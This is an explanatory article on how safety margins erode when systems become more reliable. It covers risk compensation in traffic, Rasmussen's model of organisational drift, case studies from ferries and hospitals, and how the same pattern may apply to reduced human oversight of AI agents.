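# Drift toward the boundary of safe operation when systems become more reliable

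## What does it mean for a safety gain to be used up?

When a system becomes more reliable, the people who own and run it can keep the gain as extra safety, or use it up by running the system faster, giving it harder work or doing fewer checks. Drift toward the boundary of safe operation is the gradual loss of that extra safety as the system moves back toward the conditions in which accidents happen. It may end up as close to an accident as it was before the improvement, or closer. Researchers have looked for this pattern on roads and in aircraft, mines and hospitals, and the same question now arises for artificial intelligence.

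The idea goes back at least to 1938, when Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer. They reasoned that a driver soon learns how much sooner the car can stop, and then leaves less room (quoted in Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a review of research on drivers). *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Leonard Evans, 1991) presents their argument alongside a more moderate view that Smeed gave in 1949. Smeed accepted that better roads would nearly always tempt motorists to go faster, but saw no reason why the extra speed should exactly cancel the benefit.

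Much of the later argument is about how much of a safety gain people use up. James Hedlund (2000), in a lecture to injury-prevention specialists, described the hypothesis that people "use up" the additional safety through riskier actions. They might use up a little of it, all of it (as the theory of risk homeostasis predicts), or more than all of it.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how rarely a system fails at its task. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) define it in engineering terms as the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety concerns how much harm results, whether or not anything has failed.

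A system can be reliable and still be unsafe. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander although its landing legs and software both worked as specified. The legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, the software treated those signals as a touchdown, and the engines shut off too early. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who has worked on software in hazardous systems for nearly 40 years, writes in Communications of the ACM that a perfectly reliable chemical plant may also pollute the land around it every day. She compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall, where the gun is just as reliable but far more dangerous.

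A system can also be safe without being reliable. An operator who prevents an accident by ignoring a faulty procedure has acted safely but unreliably. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that an AI agent, a program that uses other software to carry out tasks by itself, may act safely by stopping and handing over a task it cannot finish.

So a system can become more reliable without becoming safer, for two different reasons. The harm may never have come from failures, as with the lander, or people may use the improved system in more dangerous situations, as with the gun. Drift refers to the second case.

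### Margin, tempo, exposure and severity

Every system has an operating point, which describes how much work it does, at what cost, and how close it is to an accident. The boundary of acceptable performance is the limit past which people lose control and an accident can follow. The margin is the distance between the operating point and this boundary. These ideas come from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whose model describes how everyday pressures push organisations toward the boundary.

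A car that needs 40 metres to stop and has 60 metres of clear road ahead has a margin of 20 metres. If new brakes cut the stopping distance to 30 metres, the margin grows to 30. But if the driver then keeps the old ratio of clear road to stopping distance, as Gibson and Crooks predicted, the clear road shrinks to 45 metres and the margin to 15, which is less than with the old brakes.

Tempo is how fast operations follow one another and how little time remains for checking. Dulac and colleagues observe that a navy could reduce accidents on an aircraft carrier by slowing the rate of landings and waiting for ideal weather, but this would make training for combat worse. Exposure is the amount of operation, measured for example in landings, hours or miles. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues suggest counting task-hours or tool calls, where a tool call is one use of outside software by the agent.

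The usual estimate of risk multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity, meaning how much harm it does. When most failures are trivial and a few are catastrophic, the average hides the catastrophic ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for AI agents, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a respectable average.

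### Four measures that can disagree

A "safer" system can mean one with fewer failures per operation, fewer failures per day, less total harm, or a less severe worst event, and a system can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another.

The measures that conflict most often are counts and rates. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's self-driving test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times, and Zoox's did so 58 times. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, and Pan and colleagues calculate a lower rate for Waymo (0.083 events per thousand miles) than for Zoox (0.593).

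On American roads, too, the death rate per mile has fallen over the past century while total deaths have risen. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, deaths per 100 million miles fell from 18.65 in 1923, the first year with a mileage estimate, to 1.38 in 2023. Yearly deaths rose from 4,200 in 1913 to 44,762 in 2023. In 2024 the rate was 1.30 and the total 42,789, with Americans driving almost 3.3 trillion miles. Total deaths rose over the century because people drove far more miles, but these figures don't show that they drove more *because* driving was safer, since the country also had many more people and cars.

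Total harm can rise even while both the rate and the number of accidents fall. The airline association IATA (2026) reports that accidents per million flights fell from 1.42 in 2024 to 1.32 in 2025, and total accidents fell from 54 to 51, but deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. The crash of Air India flight 171 accounted for 241 of the 2025 deaths. The increase came from one very bad crash in a year with only eight fatal accidents, not from drift.

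### A worked example

Suppose a firm's automated system pays 1,000 invoices a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, which is one failure a day. An upgrade cuts the failure rate to one in 10,000. At the same volume, that would mean 0.1 failures a day, but the firm now sends the system 5,000 invoices a day and sees 0.5.

The firm expected 0.9 fewer failures a day but got only 0.5 fewer. The missing 0.4 is 44% of the expected gain. This percentage is the offset share, the part of an expected safety gain that is cancelled by changes in behaviour or use.

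Suppose the firm also trusts the system with larger invoices, so that each failure costs three times as much. If an old failure cost one unit, the expected daily loss was 1 unit before the upgrade and is now 1.5. The firm expected to save 0.9 units a day but is losing 0.5 more than before, so the offset share is 156%.

| | Invoices a day | Failure rate | Failures a day | Cost of each failure | Expected daily loss | Offset share, by loss |
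|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Upgrade, same use | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Upgrade, more invoices | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 44% |
| Upgrade, more and larger invoices | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 156% |

The general rule is short. If the failure rate falls by a factor of *k*, exposure grows by a factor of *a* and severity by a factor of *b*, then

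offset share = (*a* × *b* − 1) / (*k* − 1).

The safety gain is used up once *a* × *b* reaches *k*. For example, a tenfold improvement in reliability (*k* = 10) is used up when the volume doubles (*a* = 2) and the stakes grow fivefold (*b* = 5).

The answer also depends on which measure the firm picks. In the last row of the table, the offset share is 156% by expected loss, 44% by daily failures and zero by failures per invoice, because that rate fell exactly as promised. A manager who tracks only failures per invoice would conclude that none of the gain had been used up.

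These calculations help track where a safety gain has gone, but they don't forecast accidents, and they can't account for a severity that nobody has foreseen. Leveson is scathing about estimates of accident risk. She has examined hundreds of accident investigations and reports that in virtually every case, the system's risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen.

### Evans's feedback parameter

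Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, had already put the same idea into one equation, building on a paper of 1985:

actual change in safety = (1 + *f*) × expected change in safety.

Engineers calculate the expected change by assuming that everyone will behave as before. The feedback parameter *f* measures how people respond. The offset share is *f* with its sign reversed, so an offset of 44% is an *f* of −0.44. Evans was considering how road users respond, but the offset share here also includes owners' responses, such as adding volume or assigning harder work.

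If *f* is 0, the safety gain is as large as the engineers predicted. Evans expects values very near zero for improvements that drivers do not notice, such as protective beams inside car doors. A positive *f* would mean a larger gain than predicted.

Between 0 and −1, people use up part of the gain. Evans and Herman measured this directly on private roads in 1976. A driver waited at a crossing in a car that the experimenters could set to strong or weak acceleration, and judged the last moment when they could still cross in front of an oncoming car. The stronger setting gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of margin. They responded by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, an offset share of 74%, which left them with 0.13 seconds of extra margin.

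At −1, none of the safety gain remains. Evans places traffic signals here because a 1982 study found that new signals changed the types of crashes but not the total number. Driver education is in the same group, but only because researchers had found no evidence that it reduced crashes. A course that taught nothing useful would produce the same −1 as a good course whose graduates drove faster. The accuracy of an offset share therefore depends on the estimate of what would have happened without any response.

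When the value is below −1, the measure does harm. In a five-year study that Herms published in 1972, drivers hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crosswalks and 31 at 400 unmarked ones. More people used the painted crosswalks, but the risk to each pedestrian was still about twice as high there. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer than drivers' behavior justified.

Evans chose the neutral word "feedback" because terms such as "risk compensation" imply an explanation, and the equation contains none. The equation also doesn't predict *f*, which researchers can measure only after the change is in place, and usually with great difficulty.

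### Good trades and bad ones

An offset does not prove that anyone has made a mistake. In the economic model that Vrolix describes, a driver whose car becomes safer trades some of the new safety for speed, and can easily end up both faster and safer than before. Economists recognize a similar effect in energy use, where people with more efficient cars or appliances use them more. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner discuss this "rebound" in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, along with its extreme form, "backfire", in which total energy use goes up. *Reconsidering the Rebound Effect* gives 60% of the expected savings as a plausible upper limit on rebound, and concludes that rebound is still very likely to leave people better off, because they get something they want for the energy.

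The invoice firm might say the same. At an offset share of 44%, it processes five times as many invoices with half as many errors. Even at 156%, the expected loss per invoice has fallen from 0.001 to 0.0003, and an owner could reasonably accept the larger daily loss in exchange for a larger business.

That defence works only if the owner knows what has been given up. The pedestrians at the painted crosswalks appear to have thought they were safer; they had not decided to run twice the risk for convenience. The psychologist Klebelsberg, whose model Vrolix also reviews, attributed the danger to the gap between actual and felt safety. When people's sense of safety rises more than their actual safety, they can change their behaviour enough to lose more safety than the improvement gave them. An organisation that loses margin in this way has not made a trade, because nobody weighed the loss against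 a benefit.

The defence also fails when the added risk falls on someone else. Peltzman concluded in 1975 that American vehicle safety rules had left the highway death rate unchanged and had shifted deaths from drivers to pedestrians. The size of that effect is doubtful, since Evans puts *f* between −0.1 and 0.2 for laws requiring seat belts, which is close to no offset. But the mechanism is clear, because a better-protected driver benefits from going faster, while pedestrians face more danger and get none of the benefit.

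Insurance spreads the cost less visibly. *On the consequences of behavioural adaptations in the cost-benefits analysis* derives a condition for a road improvement to leave everyone better off even though drivers change their behaviour in response, and this condition includes the resulting change in insured losses. In a related result, *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* finds that whether compulsory safety technology leaves people better off depends partly on whether each person's actions help or harm the others.

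Rabanser and colleagues note that a coding assistant that succeeds nine times in ten can be very useful while a programmer reviews its work, but the same success rate may be unacceptable in a system that acts alone. The programmer's review is part of the safety margin. A company that drops the review because the assistant has improved is using up the gain. It may be doing so sensibly, without noticing, or to the detriment of its customers. Outsiders can seldom tell which, because public records of AI incidents list failures without the number of tasks attempted, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. As AI becomes more reliable, the people who use it may keep the extra safety, or they may increase volume and speed and reduce supervision until the margin is back where it started.

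## How does Rasmussen's model explain migration toward the boundary?

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described how an organisation can lose its safety margin without anyone deciding to give it up. He had worked for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, at first on control and safety systems for hazardous industrial plants. Accident records then led him to study the plants' operators, later their managers, and eventually the laws that managers work under. His group often found that people offset a safety improvement in one part of a system by adapting in ways nobody had predicted.

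Accident investigators usually reconstruct the sequence of events and look for whoever made a mistake, and they often attribute 70 to 80% of accidents to human error. Rasmussen thought this explained little, because people at work practically never follow instructions to the letter. Workers have several tasks under way at once, and whoever wrote the rule had only one in mind. Civil servants can strike simply by obeying every rule. Even operators in nuclear power stations repeatedly modify their instructions, which seems quite rational given their workload and limited time. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule, but that person was probably doing what everyone in the workplace normally did. Rasmussen wanted to explain how that normal practice had developed.

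### Three boundaries and two pressures

A factory can meet its production target with more staff or fewer, long inspections or short ones, and a large stock of spare parts or none. In the model, each possible way of working is a point in a space, and the operating point is the one the organisation is using now.

Three boundaries enclose the space. The first is the boundary of economic failure, beyond which the organisation cannot cover its costs. The second is the boundary of unacceptable workload, beyond which people can't or won't do the work. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, also called the accident boundary.

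Managers steadily press for efficiency, which moves the operating point away from economic failure. Rasmussen calls this pressure the "cost gradient". Staff keep looking for easier ways to do the job, which moves the operating point away from overload, and he calls this the "effort gradient". Economic failure and overload form two sides of the space, so moving away from both brings the operating point closer to the remaining side, where accidents happen.

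The pressures to save money and to save effort can conflict. According to Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries*, a commentary on Rasmussen's diagram, managers can get more output by giving people more work, and the people push back. But shortening an inspection or skipping a check saves both money and effort, so managers and staff may both be content with that.

Managers and crews also know much more about cost and effort than about safety. A manager sees an overspent budget at the end of the month, and a crew knows by the end of a shift that it is exhausted. Nobody knows exactly where the accident boundary lies, so the diagram has a second line inside the real boundary, marking where people believe it is.

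### How random variation turns into drift

The way people do a job varies from day to day because a colleague is ill, a part arrives late, or somebody tries a new method. Rasmussen compares these small local changes to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. On their own, they would leave the operating point wandering around the same place. It drifts because people are more likely to keep some changes than others.

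Suppose a maintenance crew normally spends 20 minutes inspecting a pump. One day the inspection takes 24 minutes because somebody checks a valve twice. Another day it takes 17 because they skip a reading that never seems to change. The longer inspection delays the next job and the shorter one lets everybody finish early, so the crew gradually settles on 17 minutes. Inspection times still vary randomly around the new figure, and some inspections now take 14 minutes. Nobody proposed a shorter inspection, and the crew probably couldn't say clearly when the procedure changed.

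In the model, safety campaigns create a counter-gradient, a pressure that helps keep the operating point away from the boundary. Rasmussen warns that the struggle for a good safety culture never ends, because a campaign works only while it continues, and the pressures of cost and effort persist. If the plant manager stops asking about skipped readings, the crew still has the same reasons to skip them.

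The comparison with gases also explains why Rasmussen was willing to ignore individual decisions. A physicist can work out which way a gas will flow from the pressures and the shape of the container, without following any single molecule. Rasmussen hoped to explain an organisation's migration in the same way, from its boundaries and gradients.

People sometimes cross the boundary without lasting harm because they notice in time and step back. If the crossing is irreversible, an accident may follow.

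### Why layers of protection hide the drift

Engineers protect dangerous plants with several independent defences so that one failure cannot cause a disaster, an approach called defence in depth. Rasmussen argues that when someone breaks one defence, the others still hold, so nothing visible happens and nobody learns that the plant has become less safe.

Multiple defences can conceal a large increase in risk. Suppose a plant has three independent defences, each of which fails to stop a dangerous event once in 100 times. All three fail together once in a million times, so a plant with 100 dangerous events a year can expect an accident about once in 10,000 years. If the people in charge of each defence economise a little and it starts to fail once in 10 times, all three fail together once in 1,000 times, and the plant can expect an accident every ten years. A tenfold increase in each defence's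 failure rate has made an accident a thousand times more likely, yet the people in charge may still work for years without seeing one.

In the same example, one person's safe limit depends on what others have already relaxed. If the other two defences each fail once in 100 times, the third can do the same and the plant still meets its one-in-a-million target. If the other two start failing once in 10 times each, the third can fail no more than once in 10,000. The people who run the third defence have not changed anything, but their old standard is now a hundred times too lax. They can't know this unless someone tells them about the other two.

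Rasmussen concludes that defences of this kind are likely to degenerate systematically when pressure for cost-effectiveness dominates. The calculation above also assumes that the defences fail independently, which is less plausible when the same budget cut affects all of them. He cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and argues that each disaster came from a competitive environment moving the whole organisation toward an accident, rather than from a coincidence of independent failures.

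That evidence is limited because all four cases are disasters, and many other organisations worked under similar pressure without having one. Court reports can show that drift came before an accident, but not how often drift occurs or how often it ends in an accident.

### The Zeebrugge ferry

On 6 March 1987 the passenger and vehicle ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The British government's accident page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193. The formal investigation had confirmed 188 of those deaths.

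Rasmussen's causal tree traces the accident beyond the open doors to the shipyard, the harbours and the company's offices. It links the ship's poor stability to the designers' stability analysis, equipment the shipyard had added, truck companies that routinely sent excess loads, and too many passengers. It links the way the crew docked the ship to a change in the docking procedure and to the operations managers' transfer of the Herald to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais. The tree also includes time pressure from management, the standing orders, the captain's planning, the crew's working patterns and the unsafe rules of thumb the crew had come to use.

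These people worked in different departments and organisations and made their decisions at different times, each trying to keep down the cost of one part of the operation. A person loading trucks could not see how the crew was docking the ship, and the managers who moved the ship to another port were not thinking about the weight of equipment that a shipyard had installed. An analyst can draw all the connections on one page after the accident, but Rasmussen thought the people involved would very likely have been unable to see beforehand how their decisions fitted together.

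Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) make the same point about accidents in general in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. The decisions that lead to an accident are usually sound by local standards, given the time pressure and short-term incentives. The people who make them are experts who are unaware of the dangerous side effects. In most cases, their activities have no working connection until the accident reveals one.

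Rasmussen and Svedung's main example is a truck that ran off a narrow, slippery road in snow and hit a boulder. Its tank ruptured, and oil ran into a ditch and then into a stream connected to a town's drinking water. They trace the accident to the haulage company's scheduling, the road maintenance budget, the rules for tank design and the planning of the road itself. The officials who set the maintenance budget and the engineers who designed the tank probably did not know of each other.

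The pressures on shipping also reached the organisations that were supposed to check it. Rasmussen draws on reports about supertanker and ferry accidents to describe how a depressed shipping market in the 1980s left insurers and national authorities competing for business and unable to restrain the industry. Shipowners influenced the classification societies, which set technical standards and certify that ships meet them. Outside inspectors can push an organisation back from the boundary unless they depend on it for work.

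Rasmussen concludes from this that if some extra safety measure had prevented the final mistake, another ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour would very likely have caused the accident at another time. No one can test that for a single ship, but it follows from the model, because an operating point that keeps moving near the boundary has many chances to cross it.

### What happens when engineers widen the margin

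A safety improvement moves the boundary further from the operating point, but Rasmussen expects that "the natural adaptation to the boundary will very likely compensate." His examples are radar and anti-lock brakes. He relates the effect to risk homeostasis, although he thinks people respond to how well they can control a situation rather than to an abstract level of risk.

If the operating point is as far from the new boundary as it was from the old one, the offset share is 100%. But Rasmussen adds that safety can become worse than before, depending on the recovery zone, the range of conditions in which people can still correct an error before they lose control. A redesign may push the boundary outward but shrink the recovery zone, or it may make the loss of control more abrupt.

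Suppose a car's old tyres start to slide at 80 km/h on a certain bend and lose their grip completely at 90. The driver likes to stay just below the speed where sliding starts, and takes the bend at 79. A misjudgement of 5 km/h brings the car to 84, where it slides a little and the driver corrects it. New tyres grip perfectly up to 100 km/h but lose their grip completely at 102. The driver now takes the bend at 99, and the same misjudgement brings the car to 104, where it leaves the road.

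| | Sliding starts | Control lost | Usual speed | Margin | After a 5 km/h misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tyres | 80 km/h | 90 km/h | 79 km/h | 11 km/h | Driver recovers |
| New tyres, same driving | 100 km/h | 102 km/h | 79 km/h | 23 km/h | No sliding |
| New tyres, faster driving | 100 km/h | 102 km/h | 99 km/h | 3 km/h | Driver loses control |

The new tyres should have widened the margin by 12 km/h, from 11 to 23. Instead, it shrank by 8 km/h, to 3. The offset share is 167%, even though the tyres are better and the driver's habit hasn't changed. The habit used to be safe because sliding gave an early warning, and the new tyres give almost none.

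Rasmussen's statement is a prediction, and his paper does not measure how much of a safety gain people use up. His words are consistent with people using up the whole gain, or with a net loss of safety where the recovery zone shrinks, but only field evidence can show whether either is common. He recommended making the boundary visible to the people working near it instead of only adding distance from it.

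### Near misses and marginal creep

Eight years later, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) applied the model to hospitals in *Going solid*. They were interested in how an organisation tries to stay away from a boundary whose position it does not know, since only an accident shows unambiguously where it is.

Organisations respond by setting their own limit, which Cook and Rasmussen call the marginal boundary, inside the accident boundary. Deliberately crossing the marginal boundary breaks the organisation's social norms, and people who cross it by mistake hurry back when they notice. They often call such an episode a "near miss", meaning that they crossed their own limit without reaching the accident boundary.

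The marginal boundary is set by custom, so it can move. Working close to it is cheaper and easier, and people occasionally cross it on purpose to test whether the limit is necessary. Usually nothing happens, so the organisation may conclude that the limit was too strict and come to treat what used to be a near miss as normal. Cook and Rasmussen call this outward movement of the boundary marginal creep, and they expect it during long periods without accidents.

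One of their hospital cases looks like an example. A surgical team anaesthetised a patient who would need an intensive-care bed after the operation. The bed was due to become free, but its occupant deteriorated and could not leave, so the team had to cancel the operation. They had started early because it had become routine to begin surgery expecting that a bed would be available, instead of waiting until one was. Each time a bed did become free, the routine would have looked more reasonable.

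A publicised and painful accident usually moves the marginal boundary back inward in one step. The boundary then slowly creeps outward again from its new position. An organisation's rules may therefore be strictest just after a disaster and laxer after a long run of success, even if the hazard has not changed.

In this version of the model, safety depends on how far and how suddenly the operating point moves, as well as on its distance from the boundary. A system can work close to the boundary for a long time if it moves in small steps, while a system that normally operates far from it can still have an accident if it makes a large, sudden move. Cook and Rasmussen associate small movements and a fairly fixed marginal boundary with "high reliability" organisations, such as commercial aviation and nuclear power in the United States. People in these organisations share an accurate idea of where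 they are operating, and regulators usually watch them closely. In less reliable organisations, people disagree about how close they are to the boundary, and accidents often astonish them.

### When a hospital "goes solid"

The paper's title comes from nuclear slang. A steam boiler is manageable while it contains both steam and water. If it fills completely with water, it "goes solid", and its behaviour suddenly changes and becomes hard to control. Cook and Rasmussen saw a similar change in hospitals that had run out of beds.

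A hospital normally has some slack. If intensive care is full, a new patient can wait in the emergency room or the recovery room while the rest of the hospital keeps working. Better management and information systems have allowed hospitals to cut unused capacity, which makes them more efficient but removes the slack. When every unit is full, a small delay in one ward can stop work elsewhere in the hospital.

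The main case comes from a large hospital in an American city. Surgeons were finishing a routine operation on patient A, and a nurse called the recovery room to arrange the transfer. The recovery room was full, so patient A had to stay in the operating room. Patient B was in the recovery room because intensive care, where B should have gone directly, had no free bed. Patient C occupied an intensive-care bed but was well enough to move to an ordinary ward. Patient C could not move because patient D still occupied the ward bed. Patient D was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to drive him.

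The hospital stayed in this condition for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators tried to match the expected end of each operation with the expected departure of another patient. Senior managers took part in individual decisions about beds and operations, and the hospital created a new nursing post to coordinate them.

Cook and Rasmussen also describe how staff can make the shortage worse while trying to protect their own patients. A unit may exaggerate how ill its patients are to get more nurses, or claim that an empty bed is being cleaned. A doctor may keep a patient in intensive care after that patient is ready to move, to hold the bed for someone about to have surgery. Each tactic helps one unit, but it hides a bed from the rest of the hospital and leaves nobody with an accurate picture of how close the hospital is to its limits.

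In the model, going solid makes the operating point move further and more abruptly. Cook and Rasmussen say that this makes accidents more likely, harder to foresee and harder to recover from, though it does not directly cause them. The risk is greater if marginal creep has already used up some of the distance to the boundary. A hospital may put up with the condition because its building and equipment cost much the same however many patients it has, so being full spreads those costs over more patients and may improve its finances.

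Cook and Rasmussen apply the same reasoning to new technology. They warn that if information technology moves the boundary of acceptable performance outward in health care, as enthusiasts expected, marginal creep may offset the gain. Computers also connect units more tightly, so a problem in one can spread further, and they can make it harder for staff to back away from trouble. Some systems that use barcodes to check medication had already limited staff in this way. Cook and Rasmussen do not estimate how much of the gain a hospital would lose, but they recommend introducing new systems as carefully as commercial aviation does.

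### What kind of model this is

Cook and Rasmussen call the model descriptive, not normative. It describes how organisations tend to behave but sets no rule for how close to the boundary they should work. The original diagram shows only directions, with no scale for the distance to the boundary, no strength for either gradient and no predicted rate of drift. A manager could not use it to calculate whether a plant will reach the boundary in six months or thirty years, or whether people will use up a tenth of a new margin or all of it. Researchers have since built simulations of the model.

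Rasmussen's model is hard to prove wrong because it can attribute a company's drift toward an accident to the gradients and decades of safe operation to a strong counter-gradient. It is more useful for suggesting where to look for drift, for instance at checks that take effort and have not caught anything for years.

David Woods, who has studied safety in aviation, describes an envelope with several limits, any of which can lead to an accident, much as an aircraft has both a minimum and a maximum speed. Surfing Complexity contrasts this with Rasmussen's single accident boundary. In Rasmussen's model, pressure to be faster and cheaper carries people toward the boundary, whereas Woods thinks it makes a system brittle, so that the system performs badly when it gets there. Woods is therefore more interested in whether a system can extend its limits as it approaches them.

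Drift remains difficult to measure. In 2005 Cook and Rasmussen found little or no safety work that tried to locate the operating point or reduce its movements. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, has tried to make drift observable in software systems, where many of the useful signals are shares of a total, which can mislead. If the share of a team's time spent on checking falls from 10% to 8%, the team may be checking less, or it may have hired more people for other work and be checking as much as before. Software also changes so often that a fixed set of measurements can go out of date before the rare accident that would have tested it.

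## Why would greater reliability in particular lead to thinner margins?

In Rasmussen's model, pressure to save money and effort acts on every organisation, even one whose equipment has not improved in decades. Greater reliability causes additional drift only if it changes what people ask of a system or what they believe about it. Safety researchers have argued that it changes both. People give a more capable system more work, and after a long run without failures they see less need for protection. They also lose the small failures that would have shown them how much margin they had left.

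### Demand rises to meet the new capacity

The safety researcher Larry Hirschhorn proposed "a law of systems development" at a National Patient Safety Foundation meeting in December 1997 on what medicine could learn from other hazardous industries. He said that every system always operates at its capacity, and that as soon as some improvement or new technology arrives, "we stretch it" (quoted in Woods and Cook, 1998, *Characteristics of Patient Safety*). Researchers now call this the law of stretched systems.

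Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, gave the law a more specific form. People exploit an improvement to reach "a new intensity and tempo of activity", so they do more work and leave less time between tasks. Woods drew on Cordesman and Wagner's 1996 history of the Gulf War. Designers had intended much of the equipment in that war to reduce fatigue and simplify the operators' tasks. Almost without exception it failed to lighten their load, because leaders used each advance to ask people to do more, faster and in more complex ways. Woods removed the military terms from the passage and remarked that it could have come from a study of health care or air traffic management.

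The extra output soon becomes normal. Suppose a hospital laboratory analyses 400 blood samples a day, and its staff spend the last hour of each shift rechecking odd results. Faster machines give them two hours for rechecking, but after a few months the hospital closes a smaller laboratory and sends its 150 daily samples to this one. The next budget is based on 550 samples a day, and the staff recheck results in whatever time remains. A manager who wanted the two hours back would have to defend a 27% cut in output, although 400 samples a day was acceptable a year earlier. In Rasmussen's terms, the boundary of economic failure has moved, and 400 samples a day now falls outside it.

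For Woods and Cook, safety depends on whether the people doing the work can still recover from small failures in the newer, more efficient and more complex system. *A Tale of Two Stories* (Cook and Woods, 1998), a report on the Chicago workshop, describes a case where recovery became harder. Surgeons began removing gallbladders through a few small incisions while watching a video image, instead of opening the abdomen. Patients had less pain and went home sooner, so demand was intense and the new method largely replaced the old one. But bile duct injuries became more frequent and more severe, and some patients eventually needed a liver transplant.

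A surgeon who cannot make out the anatomy on the screen can recover by switching to the open operation, but the patient then loses the benefits of the new method. Cook and Woods point out that patients, referring doctors, administrators and colleagues all react when a surgeon switches, and that their reactions influence what the surgeon does next time. They also ask whether surgeons who have trained only on the new method will be reluctant to switch even when they are very unsure. So once everybody expects the new method, surgeons may switch less often, even though nobody has forbidden it. Higher expectations don't explain all of the injuries, because surgeons with less experience of the technique also caused more of them.

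Woods thinks people keep overlooking these effects because they assume a new machine replaces a person and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. He calls this the substitution myth. The "expected change" in Evans's equation is based on the same assumption.

The law of stretched systems is a generalisation from case studies, which cannot support words as strong as "every system" and "always". It also concerns how fully people use a system rather than how safe the system is. The invoice firm described earlier could have worked at full capacity and still kept more than half of its expected safety gain, so nobody can work out an offset share from the law alone.

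### The confidence trap

More demand can reduce a margin even when everybody understands the danger. People can also lose the margin because they stop believing in the danger, as Bhardwaj and Akkermans (2024) describe in *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices*. They simulated a company that runs something hazardous, such as an aircraft fleet or a chemical plant, together with its regulator. A regulator has to rely on the operator to some extent, and Bhardwaj and Akkermans think disasters usually happen because the two gradually cooperate too closely during disaster-free periods. They consider this a more ordinary cause than "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control, and which many accounts of disasters blame.

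The simulation treats common failures and disasters separately. Operators see common failures often enough to learn to prevent them. Disasters have other causes, but the people in the model mistakenly judge the risk of disaster largely by how often common failures occur.

*Supplement S1*, the documentation for the model, sets out the equations. Most quantities run from 0 to 1, and the simulation covers ten years. It starts with learning. Each common failure adds to the operator's understanding, which makes the safety standards for such failures more effective. If *S* is that effectiveness, the number of common failures a month is

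*F* = 1 − *S*.

With the published starting values, this gives about one failure every four months. By the fifth year there is less than one a year, so the system has become more reliable.

Perceived risk, *R*, then falls toward the lower failure rate with a delay of 24 months. As it falls, the regulator's trust in the operator, *T*, rises toward 1 − *R* with a delay of 12 months. More trust means closer cooperation:

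cooperation = 0.5 × *T* / 0.8.

Cooperation in turn reduces the disaster prevention capacity, *C*. This is the buffer that stops a dangerous event from becoming a disaster, and it includes things like preventive maintenance and strict tolerance limits. The level that the regulator and operator aim for is

target for *C* = 1 − cooperation,

and the real buffer follows the target with a delay of 24 months. When perceived risk is 0.8, trust settles at 0.2 and the target is 0.88. When perceived risk has fallen to 0.1, trust settles at 0.9 and the target is only 0.44. The regulator and the operator have agreed to halve the buffer, and their only new information is that common failures have become rare.

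Meanwhile, the industry takes longer to update its safety standards. In the model, failures prompt the industry to revise them, so an update takes 12/*F* months, where *F* is the failure rate. That is a little under four years at the starting failure rate and about 14 years by the fifth year. The standards also go out of date by roughly 10% a year, as operators bring in new parts and materials and find new uses for the equipment. Once failures are rare, the standards go out of date faster than the industry updates them.

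The likelihood of a dangerous event, *L*, depends on the level of the industry's standards, *I*, and on how safely the operator actually works, *O*. It follows a gap,

*G* = 1 − (*O* × *I*),

with a delay of 24 months. If *O* and *I* are both 0.7, the gap is 0.51. If both slip to 0.53, it is 0.72. The size of a disaster is then

*D* = max(0, *L* − *C*) × impact.

While *L* is below *C*, the buffer absorbs every dangerous event and *D* is zero. Once *L* rises above *C*, a disaster is certain. Despite its name, *L* works more like a load on a bridge than like a probability, because the model has no randomness.

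In the main run, perceived risk falls for the first four years while the operator's safety slowly declines. In month 52 the gap passes 0.72, the threshold for whistleblowing, and an insider goes public. This raises perceived risk a little, but not enough to prevent a disaster at about month 63. Perceived risk then jumps and the industry re-examines its practices, which makes operations much safer. The re-examination dies away about 30 months later, and safety begins to decline again before the ten-year run ends.

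The model does not include the law of stretched systems, and it partly assumes the opposite because it fixes the maximum productivity. The operator lets safety slip to raise productivity, and only failures keep productivity below the maximum. As failures become rarer, there is less productivity left to gain, and this part of the drift slows from about 2.3% a month at the start to about 0.6% in the fifth year. In the simulation, greater reliability causes harm only through trust and frozen standards. If managers also raised their targets after each improvement, as Woods expects, the operator would lose safety faster than the simulation shows.

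### The parameters that mattered most

Bhardwaj and Akkermans raised and lowered each of the model's constants by 10% to see which ones affected the disaster. At most a dozen made a significant difference. A disaster still happened in all 24 runs with those twelve, though its timing and size varied, and preventing it took bigger changes.

| What they changed | From | To | Result over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
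| Cooperation that the industry regards as normal | 0.5 | 0.3 or less | No disaster |
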